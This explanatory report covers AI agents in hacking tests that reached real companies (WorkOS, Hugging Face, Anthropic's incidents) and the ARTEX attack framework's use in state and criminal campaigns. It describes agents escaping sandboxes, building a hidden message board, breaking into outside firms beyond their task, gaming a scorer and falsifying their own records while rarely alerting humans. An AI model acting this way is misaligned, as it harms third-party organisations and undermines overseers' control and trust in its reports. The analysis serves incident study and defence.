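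There may also have been no barrier, because the researcher let the agent use the internet and it mistook a real system for a target. Testers sometimes allow internet access. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately given it to Claude Mythos 5 in a test where the model then took unauthorised actions. If that happened at WorkOS, "escape" would be a misleading word. The agent would have shown poor judgement about which systems it was allowed to attack, and the researcher would have taken a known risk by relying on that judgement. ARTEX may be prone to this kind of error. In *ARTEX, go hack yourself*, Joensen (2026) describes running it against his own security firm with a model he had chosen, and finding that it soon turned to similar-looking companies outside the scope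 of the test.

WorkOS wrote that the agent had escaped an "isolated" environment, which is some evidence that it wasn't allowed internet access. But a researcher could also honestly describe a container as isolated. Programmers often run software in a container, which keeps it away from the other files on the same computer but usually lets it connect to the internet by default. Many agents also need some outside connection to work, because the model runs on another company's servers. A careful researcher would allow only that connection, or keep the part that talks to the model outside the sandbox, but a less careful one might leave all internet access open.

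Nothing in the public record establishes which of these possibilities is correct, and two of them could both be true. For example, an agent could escape through a misconfigured barrier and then mistake WorkOS for one of the benchmark's fictional companies.

In all three cases, "unintended" describes only the researcher's wishes. The agent signed in to the tool and requested record after record, which software does not do merely by reaching a website by accident.

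### The five days between first access and bulk retrieval

The agent first got into the tool on 25 October and copied the records on 30 October. If the researcher wanted no contact with WorkOS, the five-day gap raises the question of why they did not stop the agent.

Perhaps nobody was monitoring the test. The agent could have been running the whole time, with the researcher planning to read the results at the end. Or there could have been several shorter runs. If the researcher didn't clear ARTEX's shared store of findings between runs, a later agent could have picked up a working sign-in that an earlier one had found. In either case the researcher's supervision was poor, because even a quick look at the record after 25 October would probably have shown the name of a real company.

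A less innocent possibility is that the researcher looked, saw that the agent was inside a real company's tool, and let it continue out of curiosity. The first contact would then have been an accident, but the bulk retrieval would not. There is no evidence that this happened. WorkOS's statement describes the contact as unintended for the whole five days, but the company has published nothing that would rule out this possibility for the later part.

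The bulk retrieval had already ended when WorkOS staff noticed it. The agent may have finished what it was doing, reached a time limit, or been stopped by the researcher. If the researcher stopped it after seeing what it was copying, they knew about the breach on 30 October but did not contact WorkOS until 3 November at the earliest, while WorkOS was treating the breach as an attack by an unknown party. If the researcher learned of the breach from the first bulletin, the delay is much easier to excuse, but then nobody had noticed that a test agent had copied a real company's customer records.

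The gap is not suspicious in itself, since much larger organisations have missed similar intrusions. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not realise its own test was connected to the Hugging Face breach until it contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials. Anthropic disclosed its incidents at the end of July, though the earliest took place in April. A lone researcher with a few unattended runs could easily have overlooked one intrusion for five days.

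### Whether to believe the researcher

The best reason to believe the researcher is that they came forward. An intruder with bad intentions could have stayed silent after the first bulletin and let suspicion fall on the China-linked groups already known to use ARTEX. The researcher gave WorkOS detailed evidence of their responsibility and accepted some legal risk, though how much may depend partly on their intent. Coming forward would count for less if WorkOS was already close to identifying them, but the company has not said whether it had any leads.

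The claim that an AI agent accidentally escaped a test and broke into a company is also more plausible than it might have seemed in early 2025, because by November 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed something similar in their own tests. WorkOS has not reported any attempt to sell the records or demand money for them, which is also consistent with an accident.

Both the researcher and WorkOS benefit from an innocent explanation. WorkOS could tell worried customers that the records had gone to a cooperative researcher who had since deleted them, rather than to spies or extortionists. Its first bulletin had included a section on the wider rise of "agentic attacks", but four days later it thanked the person responsible for the breach. The new account also gave WorkOS little reason to press the researcher in public about how the agent escaped, although the company may have done so in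 private.

None of this suggests that WorkOS was dishonest. It didn't use the researcher's story to excuse itself, and the four security gaps it listed are just as embarrassing whether the intruder was a spy or an AI agent being tested. WorkOS would also look much worse if the records later turned up for sale. But it may still have accepted the researcher's explanation more readily because that explanation was welcome.

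If the agent did not escape, the researcher may have run ARTEX against real companies without their permission to see how well it performed, meant no harm, and later described this as a benchmark that went wrong. Security researchers do sometimes test systems without permission, and this explanation is likelier than a malicious attack. It would account for the matching logs, the decision to come forward and the deletion just as well as an escape does. It would also explain why the benchmark is unnamed and why there is no account of how the agent got out, though ordinary caution or a lawyer's advice could explain those too. Malice therefore looks unlikely, but there is almost no evidence yet for the specific claim that the agent escaped from an isolated environment.

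The agent's own records could probably settle whether the escape was accidental. They should show what goal the researcher set, which systems were meant to be targets, when the agent first turned to WorkOS and what it thought the company was. Anthropic found its incidents by reading such records, an approach that the security company Sophos noted with approval. In a broader search later, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and found no other cases as serious. The records from one researcher's benchmark would take far less reading. The researcher could in principle have altered them, but WorkOS could check the part that overlaps with its own logs. Some of the evidence the researcher handed over may have come from these records, but WorkOS has not said whether it saw the parts from before the agent reached its systems.

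## ARTEX from public release to use in deliberate attacks

A user called Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, on 26 July 2026. Its author made it unavailable on 8 October, 17 days before the researcher's agent first got into the sales tool. The researcher had therefore either kept an earlier download or got a copy from somewhere else. Anyone can alter a copy, so the agent may not have behaved exactly as the original code would have.

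### From release to withdrawal

Most accounts date ARTEX's release to July, but *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) puts it in August. A Chinese security engineer wrote the tool, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026).

Reuters found that the project's GitHub page said ARTEX was for personal learning, code research and local checks, and told users not to test real online systems with it. The FBI describes the author's intention more broadly, as authorised security testing within a defined scope. Read strictly, the GitHub wording would rule out even a company's tests of its own live website, such as those WorkOS now runs. The wording was only a notice, and attackers ignored it.

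The design suits attackers and honest testers equally well, since the operator sets the agents' goal and chooses the model they run on. ARTEX works with Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models as well as with Chinese models such as DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi. The FBI said attackers preferred DeepSeek's models because they were capable and cheap and lacked visible safeguards. A developer that closes an attacker's account may achieve little, because the attacker can switch to another developer's model or to one that runs on their own computers.

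Attackers were using ARTEX by August. The code also spread quickly, and Zorz reported that it had more than 12,000 forks by the time the author withdrew it. A fork is a copy of a project that another user makes under their own GitHub account. Many people fork a project and never run it, so the number of users, including attackers, can't be inferred from the number of forks. The FBI estimated that ARTEX collected 1,500 to 2,000 stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark, in its first ten weeks. Popular projects usually have more stars than forks, so the two figures are hard to reconcile. Perhaps people rushed to save copies in the last days before the withdrawal, or automated accounts made some of the forks, but neither Zorz nor the FBI explains the gap.

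On 7 October the security company CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to an attack on South Korea's financial sector. The next day ARTEX's author said in a statement that malicious people had abused the tool, denied any responsibility for their crimes and took the code offline.

### The South Korean banks

CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) describes computers that an attacker used in a campaign against South Korean financial institutions. CrowdStrike could tell from these computers that data had been stolen. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) dates the breaches to late September and early October.

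By 9 October, at least nine banks had reported attacks or been named as targets by the local press, but the damage varied widely. Shinhan Bank said the attack had compromised the personal information of about 25,000 customers, while KB Kookmin Bank reported 119. The FBI later put the total for the whole campaign at about 67,000 people.

CrowdStrike believes that one person was behind the attacks. Adam Meyers, who leads its work on tracking attackers, told reporters that AI had let "one human" target many organisations in a very short time. The person ran ARTEX with several models and also asked Claude directly where criminals usually sell stolen Korean data. That question is good evidence for CrowdStrike's view that the motive was money. It also gives some idea of how the work was divided, since the person was thinking about buyers while the agents did much of the breaking in.

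The evidence about who the person was is weaker. CrowdStrike concluded with "moderate confidence" that they spoke Chinese, because they had written to the models in Chinese and because ARTEX comes from a Chinese developer. The language is a reasonable clue, but the tool's origin is very weak evidence, since anyone could download ARTEX and the WorkOS researcher, whose nationality nobody has reported, also used it. CrowdStrike also found a CV that the person had asked Claude to write, and thought the personal details in it were probably the attacker's own, though they could as easily belong to an invented identity or to somebody else. A man who answered a phone number that CrowdStrike had published said he knew nothing about the matter.

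### ConnectWise and the figure of 2,250

The next case, two weeks later, involved a group with far more resources. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes an attack on customers of ConnectWise, a maker of IT management software, to a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 and considers aligned with the Chinese state. In a supply-chain attack, the intruder breaks into a supplier to reach its customers. The intruders got in through ConnectWise's Cloud Backup service, which had access to customers' Microsoft 365 accounts, where organisations keep email and documents.

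Before turning to ConnectWise, the group spent four days, ending on 14 October, trying to guess its way into 327 accounts at eight organisations, according to *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026). Microsoft counted more than 151,000 failed attempts, at a peak of 2,900 a minute, and no successes. The group moved on to ConnectWise on 15 October and got into a number of its customers' accounts. The agents' speed had not overcome the eight organisations' sign-in protections, but it achieved a great deal once the group had found a supplier that other organisations trusted. ConnectWise shut the service down on 17 October and began restoring it four days later.

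Microsoft wrote that ARTEX had let Storm-0940 "reach more than 2,250 tenants", and gave a rate of 2,900 attempted sign-ins a minute. A tenant is one organisation's separate account with Microsoft's online services. "Reach" is vague, but the rate was for attempts, and Zorz reported attempted sign-ins to more than 2,250 tenants. Microsoft did not say how many customers the group had compromised. It found further activity by the intruders in "multiple" customers' systems, and cautioned that even a successful sign-in doesn't necessarily mean that anyone viewed or took data.

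Within a day, a headline claimed that an AI agent had hacked all 2,250 tenants. Windows Forum's *Storm-0940 Used ConnectWise Apps to Target 2,250 Microsoft 365 Tenants, Microsoft Says* (2026) points out that this went beyond Microsoft's own report. Three weeks later the FBI made a similar mistake, writing in its alert of 13 November that the compromise had "enabled access to" more than 2,250 tenants. When JC Post, a local US news site, reprinted the alert on 19 November as *FBI warning* (2026), the wording was "attempted sign-ins to", so the FBI had probably corrected its text in between. Microsoft has not published the number of compromised organisations, which is presumably smaller than 2,250 and perhaps much smaller.

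The rate in Microsoft's sentence is also slightly puzzling. Microsoft gave the same figure, 2,900 a minute, as the peak of the failed password guessing, which involved only eight organisations, so the sentence may combine figures from two stages of the campaign.

Microsoft gave much less detail about the people involved than CrowdStrike had in the Korean case. It described the agents as acting "on behalf of the threat actor" and ARTEX as needing little human interaction. Zorz reported that the security company Wiz has since seen Storm-0940 target other IT and software suppliers, again apparently to reach their customers' data. WorkOS is such a supplier, which helps explain why its breach at the end of October looked like another of these attacks.

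### VAPOR PANDA

Another large campaign was under way at the time of the WorkOS breach. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), published on 29 October, describes a China-linked spying group that the company has known about since 2021. Starting on 17 October, the group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. The targets included several foreign ministries, the offices of a European country's president and prime minister, telephone companies, and 19 US organisations in fields such as semiconductors, defence and nuclear energy.

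The number of successful attacks depends on what counts as success. *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026) gives about 140 compromised organisations. This figure comes from CrowdStrike's statement that about 70% of the targets were either confirmed compromises or cases where it had moderate confidence of a break-in. CrowdStrike has not published the split, so an unknown number of the 140 are unconfirmed. *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (The Hacker News, 2026) gives nine organisations where CrowdStrike confirmed that the intruders did something further after getting in.

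These figures are consistent, because an intruder may get into a system and leave it for later, and investigators can confirm further activity only where they can see it. But nine is the most certain number, and "140 compromised in 11 days" is much less certain than it sounds.

A person supervised the agents throughout. According to The Hacker News, the operator let several intrusions run at once and stepped in to direct them, for instance by telling the agents which kind of password to look for or asking them to identify machines with security software. In CrowdStrike's assessment, the agents let a small team pursue more targets but did not change the group's goals.

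Meyers told Kapko that a human intruder at a keyboard typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, and that with ARTEX the rate could exceed 1,500. That is nearly 40 times as many, but an experienced person may need only one command where an agent tries thirty. In a single intrusion, the planner agents took in about 1.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Much of this was probably repeated text, because at every step the framework sends the model a record of what has happened so far. This is wasteful but affordable with cheap models. Meyers thought a campaign against 200 targets would cost the group very little.

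He also said that the attacks used no new techniques. The targets faced known methods carried out faster than they were used to, and WorkOS had been in roughly the same position.

### Agents that hunt for keys

Some attackers have used ARTEX for more routine theft. Programmers sometimes publish code on GitHub without noticing that it contains a credential. According to Zorz, Microsoft reported on 5 November that unnamed attackers had been using ARTEX since August to search for such credentials. The agents used those that still worked to enter organisations' cloud accounts, where they stole more credentials, including some for AI services. In one case, an agent went from searching to stealing data in five minutes.

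In a report on 13 November, which Greig summarised, Amazon found that several China-linked groups were stealing access to AI models on a large scale. The groups used the stolen credentials to run agents that looked for more, so the victims were in effect paying for the attacks. Where this works, attackers with little money can use strong models they could not otherwise afford. Amazon also found a campaign against cryptocurrency exchanges that used faked live video to get past identity checks.

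CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, said that such operations now run with minimal human intervention. This is more plausible for key-hunting than for espionage. Key-hunting is repetitive, and an agent can check its own success by testing whether a credential works. Espionage requires deciding which ministry matters and which of its documents are worth reading, and in the VAPOR PANDA case a person still made decisions like these.

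### The FBI alert and the surviving copies

The FBI's alert of 13 November was the first official US warning to cover the campaigns together. It dated malicious use of ARTEX to at least August and listed ten targeted sectors, including banking, government, health care and law. Companies had already reported much of its content, including the warning that ARTEX was still available after its withdrawal. People could still get it through forks, adapted versions, archived copies and a paid edition.

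Researchers have tried to measure how many people run ARTEX by counting internet-visible consoles, the control pages from which an operator directs the agents. The security company Censys found more than 1,600 in early November. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports a later count of 8,427, covering June to 24 November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the author withdrew the code. The second figure is probably higher partly because it includes every console seen over nearly six months, even those that may have existed for only a day. Both counts miss consoles on private networks and include those run by researchers and companies' own security testers.

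Even with those doubts, nine in ten of the visible consoles appeared after the withdrawal, so it clearly didn't stop the spread. It may have made little difference either way, because CrowdStrike's report had made the tool famous the day before, and many of the new users may be defenders who wanted to understand the threat.

Copies of ARTEX can endanger the people who run them. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports that one copy contained a backdoor, a hidden way in for whoever planted it. Anyone who ran that copy could have exposed their own computer and anything the agents had collected. A company using it to test its own systems could have given a stranger a list of its weaknesses. Flaws in ARTEX itself, reported in December, add to the risk. Because the original is no longer publicly available, it is also harder for users to check whether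 someone has tampered with a copy.

On 5 December the FBI extended its warning about ARTEX to all AI attack frameworks. ThreatRoundup's summary of the notice stresses that people still choose the targets and supervise the runs. The FBI did not name any victims or say how many incidents there had been. A few days earlier, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to such incidents at federal, state and local bodies. Switzerland's national cyber security centre has confirmed five attacks involving AI agents.

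### Who supplies the evidence

Almost everything public about these campaigns comes from CrowdStrike, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Wiz and Censys, which all sell protection against such attacks. These companies are also best placed to know what happened, because their software runs on the victims' machines or the attackers pass through their systems.

Their interest affects what they emphasise more than the facts they report. Meyers told Kapko that organisations needed better visibility of their machines and user identities, which is sensible advice but also what CrowdStrike sells. He said that the company had observed about 45 attacks by "agentic adversaries" in September and 126 so far in October. Attacks probably did increase, but ARTEX became well known on 7 October, and analysts who have just learned to recognise a tool will find it in places where they would have missed it a month before.

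The FBI's alert is only partly independent, because it cites other publications throughout and takes its count of exposed consoles from Censys. Better confirmation comes from organisations that had to admit they were harmed. Shinhan and KB Kookmin publicly admitted losing customers' data, and ConnectWise switched off a paid service. The VAPOR PANDA figures have less support of this kind. CrowdStrike described most of the victims without naming them, as in "a European country's foreign ministry", so outsiders can't ask them to confirm its account.

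### The dispute over publishing such tools

TechSpot's *FBI says hackers are using an autonomous AI tool* (2026) explains that security teams use software like ARTEX to probe their own defences before an attacker does. Companies that can't afford regular human testers gain the most from a free version. Open code also lets defenders study how the tool works and what its traffic looks like. WorkOS itself adopted ARTEX days after an ARTEX agent had copied its records.

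Zorz compares ARTEX with Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, two older tools that professional testers rely on and attackers have long used too. Metasploit is a free collection of ready-made attacks, open to anyone since 2003. Cobalt Strike is a commercial product whose maker vets its buyers, but criminals have used pirated copies for years. Zorz thinks ARTEX is going from testing tool to attack tool in the same way, but much faster.

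This history gives some support to the case for open release. Metasploit and Cobalt Strike have both helped criminals, but they also helped a generation of defenders learn their trade, and few security professionals would wish Metasploit had never existed. Selling Cobalt Strike only to approved customers also failed to keep it from criminals.

The comparison with Metasploit is weaker when it comes to skill. Someone using Metasploit still has to pick a suitable attack, understand the result and work out what to do next. ARTEX agents do much of that themselves. A shortage of skilled attackers used to protect many badly defended systems, because nobody competent had time to attack them. A tool that removes that shortage could do more harm than Metasploit did, even if it uses only techniques that Metasploit already had.

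Defenders also gain less from a discovery than attackers do. An attacker can use a fault immediately, while a company that finds it has to repair it, perhaps by replacing an old system, and keep the rest of its work going. WorkOS was already moving its internal tools to a newer platform when the agent got in. More testing would have shown which tool to move first, but this would have helped only if WorkOS had moved it before someone exploited it.

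The effect of ARTEX's release depends largely on what attackers would have done without it. By September, Google Threat Intelligence Group had observed the more advanced attackers starting to move from asking models for help to having agents carry out the work. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Chinese-linked hackers have also used a similar framework called CyberStrikeAI. Storm-0940 and VAPOR PANDA are both at least five years old, and could presumably have built a framework or adopted another one, though with some delay.

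The lone operator in the Korean case, who was working for money, seems much less likely than the state-backed groups to have been able to build anything comparable to ARTEX. The FBI's warning that ARTEX helps people with minimal expertise is about attackers of this sort. If so, the public release did the most harm by helping small criminals, and made less difference to the state-backed groups that got most of the headlines. The evidence for this is thin, consisting of one case and guesses about what two secretive groups could have done without ARTEX.

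Developers have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. They could give a new tool to known security teams first, allowing them some months to fix what it finds. Copies would leak eventually, as Cobalt Strike's did, but the delay would still help defenders somewhat. Developers could also build in limits, such as blocking the tool's use on any target whose owner has not confirmed permission. Users can delete that check if the code is open, so such limits would mostly prevent honest mistakes, possibly including an accidental escape of the kind the WorkOS researcher described.

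Autumn-27 restricted access to ARTEX only after the code had been public for ten weeks. By then, people who wanted to misuse it could get it elsewhere, so the restriction mainly affected those who would have respected the author's wishes.

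## OpenAI's test models and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, three months before the WorkOS breach, AI agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts shared AI models and datasets. The Hugging Face breach is the best-documented case of test agents reaching a real company, because both companies published detailed accounts and outside researchers read the agents' records.

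### The ExploitGym test

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark from researchers at UC Berkeley, the Max Planck Institute, UC Santa Barbara and Arizona State. Willison (2026) explains on his weblog that it measures whether a model can turn a reported software flaw into a working attack. An agent proves it succeeded by returning a hidden string of text called a flag. The agent is told that it must get the flag through one specified flaw and that any other route will count as a failure.

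Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in teams, and never intended to release. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had "reduced cyber refusals" for the test. The company had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, to measure the most the models could do.

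Many of the tasks were probably impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) cites an estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be attacked through the specified flaw. (Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt at the AI safety group Redwood Research.) OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. It had launched tens of thousands of agents and given some enough computing budget to run for days, so those stuck on an impossible task had time to look for another way to pass.

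### From the test to Hugging Face

OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the open internet. The agents got out through previously unknown flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They also used the service to leave each other messages. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board, where they left more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, by the same count.

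The agents did not need the attack to cheat on the test. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, so they could have produced the right answer to any task. But they had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had found the flag and fail them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and according to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had.

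In its July statement, OpenAI wrote that the models had broken in to get the test's solutions, and the press repeated this. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most agents instead wanted information about the scorer so that they could fool it. They had an AI model sort the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classed about 60% as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% as mainly looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. The researchers did not check this sorting closely, and many agents had both motives.

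The companies' own accounts give these dates:

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests after a short pause |
| 8 | Agents reach the internet |
| 9 | Agents take over an application belonging to a customer of Modal Labs |
| 10 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online |
| 11–13 | Agents operate inside Hugging Face's systems |
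| 13 | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing who is behind it |
| 19 | OpenAI gets an alert about its own systems and begins stopping the tests |
| 20 | The two companies realise they are investigating the same incident |
| 21 | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

Reports differ on how long the intrusion lasted, mainly because Hugging Face initially misstated it. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company's reconstruction, which runs from early on 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July, about four and a half days. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that the agents were inside Hugging Face for only the last two and a half days, and that the company later corrected its wording. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent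 root cause investigations* still places all of the recorded actions within two and a half days.

Hugging Face recorded about 17,600 actions. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of them failed, but the rest gradually opened a way in.

### What the agents reached

By OpenAI's count, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face. They took full control of at least one machine and got administrator access to a whole group of connected machines. They downloaded four private collections of source code and obtained credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts and internal messaging service. They also copied private files belonging to CyberGym, another hacking benchmark, including a 731-megabyte file.

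Hugging Face identified five customer datasets that the agents reached, all apparently connected with benchmarks. Dubach warns that this figure is easy to misread because it covers only the customer content that the company identified, not the internal systems. In its first notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company reported no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and said it had checked its published software and found it clean. The agents did edit one private code repository and propose a change to it, but the change never reached the live service.

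The agents also got into a customer's account at Modal Labs, a company that rents out computing power. The customer was running a CyberGym application that anyone on the internet could use without signing in. The agents took control of the application and used it to reach the internet more freely, then as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. Modal confirmed that the agents had not broken into its own platform. By 28 July OpenAI had found that its agents had used four accounts on four outside services during the incident, apparently including this one. They stored data in one of the others and only read information in the remaining two.

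The Modal customer resembles WorkOS more than any other organisation in the case does. It had no connection with OpenAI's test, and it had left a minor piece of software open to the internet. Hugging Face was harder to breach, and the agents had to exploit several new flaws to do it.

### How Hugging Face found the intruder first

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and links between several alerts exposed the break-in. The attack had already slowed when the company cut off access on 13 July. Most of the agents coordinating it had stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended the agents' runs, but don't know what it was.

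Hugging Face then tried to use leading commercial AI models to read through the recorded actions, but their safety filters blocked the work because it involved sending the models large amounts of real attack code. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with freely downloadable weights, on its own computers. It wrote that this let it finish in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face did not yet know that OpenAI had removed the same kind of filter from the agents that carried out the attack.

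When Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, it knew that an AI agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model the system used. The company had already reported the incident to law enforcement.

OpenAI read the notice and contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the intruder had taken any of its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this to 16 July, but OpenAI's own report gives 17 July. OpenAI's agents were still running. On 19 July they broke further into the company's research systems and set off an alert. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the tests, but did not yet see a connection with Hugging Face.

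They found the connection on 20 July, among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. The files contained Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI contacted the company to have them cancelled. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after its own breach. It had also found the same account during its investigation, along with the address of an OpenAI server.

In its statement the next day, OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The team did discover the activity in OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, but by then Hugging Face had found the attack on itself, ended it and told the public. OpenAI had not noticed any of the attack from its own side before then.

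### The dispute over "rogue"

By late August journalists were calling this a "rogue" AI attack, as in Forlini's (2026) *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research accepts "rogue" as a word for behaviour far outside what anyone intended, even when the AI has no malicious goals. Other commentators focused more on the test itself or on how OpenAI supervised it.

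The agents' written reasoning, which models of this kind produce before they act, supports Hobbhahn's use of the word. Wijk and colleagues found many passages in which agents recognised that they were outside the task. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server", which Hugging Face clearly was not. Another decided to continue after noting that its peers were doing the same and that its own task was impossible. More than 90% of the agents active on the board at the height of the attack took part in it. The researchers found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but found none that did. So the agents had not simply mistaken a real company for part of the test, which is one possible explanation for the WorkOS breach.

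There is also decent evidence that the agents meant no damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's reconstruction, told Forlini that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He said every destructive request it made to the company's cloud service used a setting that only simulates the result. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), one agent held back from deleting or restarting machines because of "huge ethical risks", though it went on using its stolen access. Another refused to take part at all. When an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, a second one vetoed it as manipulation of a real person. However, that second agent had itself found the Hugging Face credentials and the first way into the company's servers.

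The agents' honesty is harder to judge. They worked hard to falsify their own records, but as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, they did so to fool the automated scorer, and they rarely wrote about hiding from people. The researchers had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to search it. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, so they could have missed worse behaviour.

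A second group of commentators blames the test. Several readers made this case in comments on the LessWrong copy of the investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. One argued that impossible tasks are among the surest ways to make a model cheat, and that researchers should stop using ExploitGym. OpenAI's figures fit this argument. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Another reader pointed out that the benchmark's public scoring code penalises flags found by the wrong route, so it was reasonable, though mistaken, for the agents to believe the scorer was strict.

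Dubach also considers it a weakness when explanations look only at the model, because so much depends on the security, tools and permissions around it. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model would attack outside systems during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and software that ordinary customers get. A change that large means the model doesn't have a fixed tendency to break into companies.

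OpenAI found that even before this test, during training, the research model had increasingly probed its surroundings whenever the expected tools were missing or broken. Training had sometimes rewarded the probing because it got the task done. The impossible tasks therefore gave the model many chances to do something it had already learned. Researchers at METR and Redwood doubt that stronger barriers will be enough as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

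The charge of careless supervision has the clearest evidence, nearly all of it from OpenAI's own report. In late May, a team at the company noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were exchanging messages and using the package service to get into other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July, the agents' traffic knocked out the package service, and the next day OpenAI discovered that the agents had taken administrator control of it. The company rebuilt the service, closed the holes it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC.

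OpenAI acknowledges that some of these early signs could have led to a quicker response, and says the managers handling incidents had not realized how important the messages were. It also says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That may well be right, but the monitoring was installed after the break-in, when it was much easier to know what to look for.

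"Careless" seems fair for restarting the tests so soon, but harsh for failing to foresee a flaw that nobody knew about. Closer supervision would probably have ended the run in June, but it would not have changed what the model was inclined to do, and Hobbhahn's "rogue" is a reasonable word for that inclination. Many people will take it to mean that the models had turned against OpenAI, though, while the record mostly shows them trying to pass OpenAI's test. People who talk about rogue models also tend to leave out the staff who decided to carry on.

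### What the companies published

Hugging Face disclosed the breach three days after it ended and published a 23-page reconstruction on 27 July. Forlini contrasted the reconstruction with the seven bullet points that OpenAI added to its statement the next day. OpenAI did not publish its full report until 26 August. The report names the benchmark and one of the two models, describes the flaws, and lists the main events to the minute, including the warnings that OpenAI's staff had missed. The case also led Anthropic to search the records of its own tests.

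Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt published their findings on the same day. They had spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI limited them to seven questions, which did not include how the behaviour arose in training or whether the company had responded well. It could remove any non-public information from their text, and they could not run the research model themselves. One LessWrong reader argued that nobody should call such a report independent, since future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill. The three researchers disclosed the limits on their work and wrote that OpenAI had cut nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they marked in the text.

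They also needed three visits to get an accurate account. The records OpenAI first gave them covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. They didn't discover that agents had successfully falsified parts of the records until the last visit, when they had records of nearly all the activity.

WorkOS's two bulletins are far less detailed than Hugging Face's reconstruction, and the researcher has provided nothing comparable to OpenAI's report. In the Hugging Face case, outsiders could compare OpenAI's account with Hugging Face's and with what the agents had written at the time. The comparison showed that OpenAI's first explanation of why its agents had attacked Hugging Face was incomplete, even though the company had the records and no obvious reason to mislead anyone about it. The WorkOS researcher may likewise be sincere about the escape but wrong about how it happened.

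## Anthropic, Meta and Google test agents that reached real companies

OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which led Anthropic to search the records of its own past hacking tests for similar cases. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day, after finding some in which Claude might have been online. By the next day it had found three cases in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

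The search covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have had internet access, and six of them included a break-in. A run is a single test session in which a model gets a task and the evaluators log what it does (Fortune, 2026).

In August, while collecting material for METR, which also investigated OpenAI's case, Anthropic found records that the search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, about three months earlier than any of the others. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of all kinds and found nothing else as serious. On 9 September it published a much longer assessment of all four incidents, which involved four models and seven runs.

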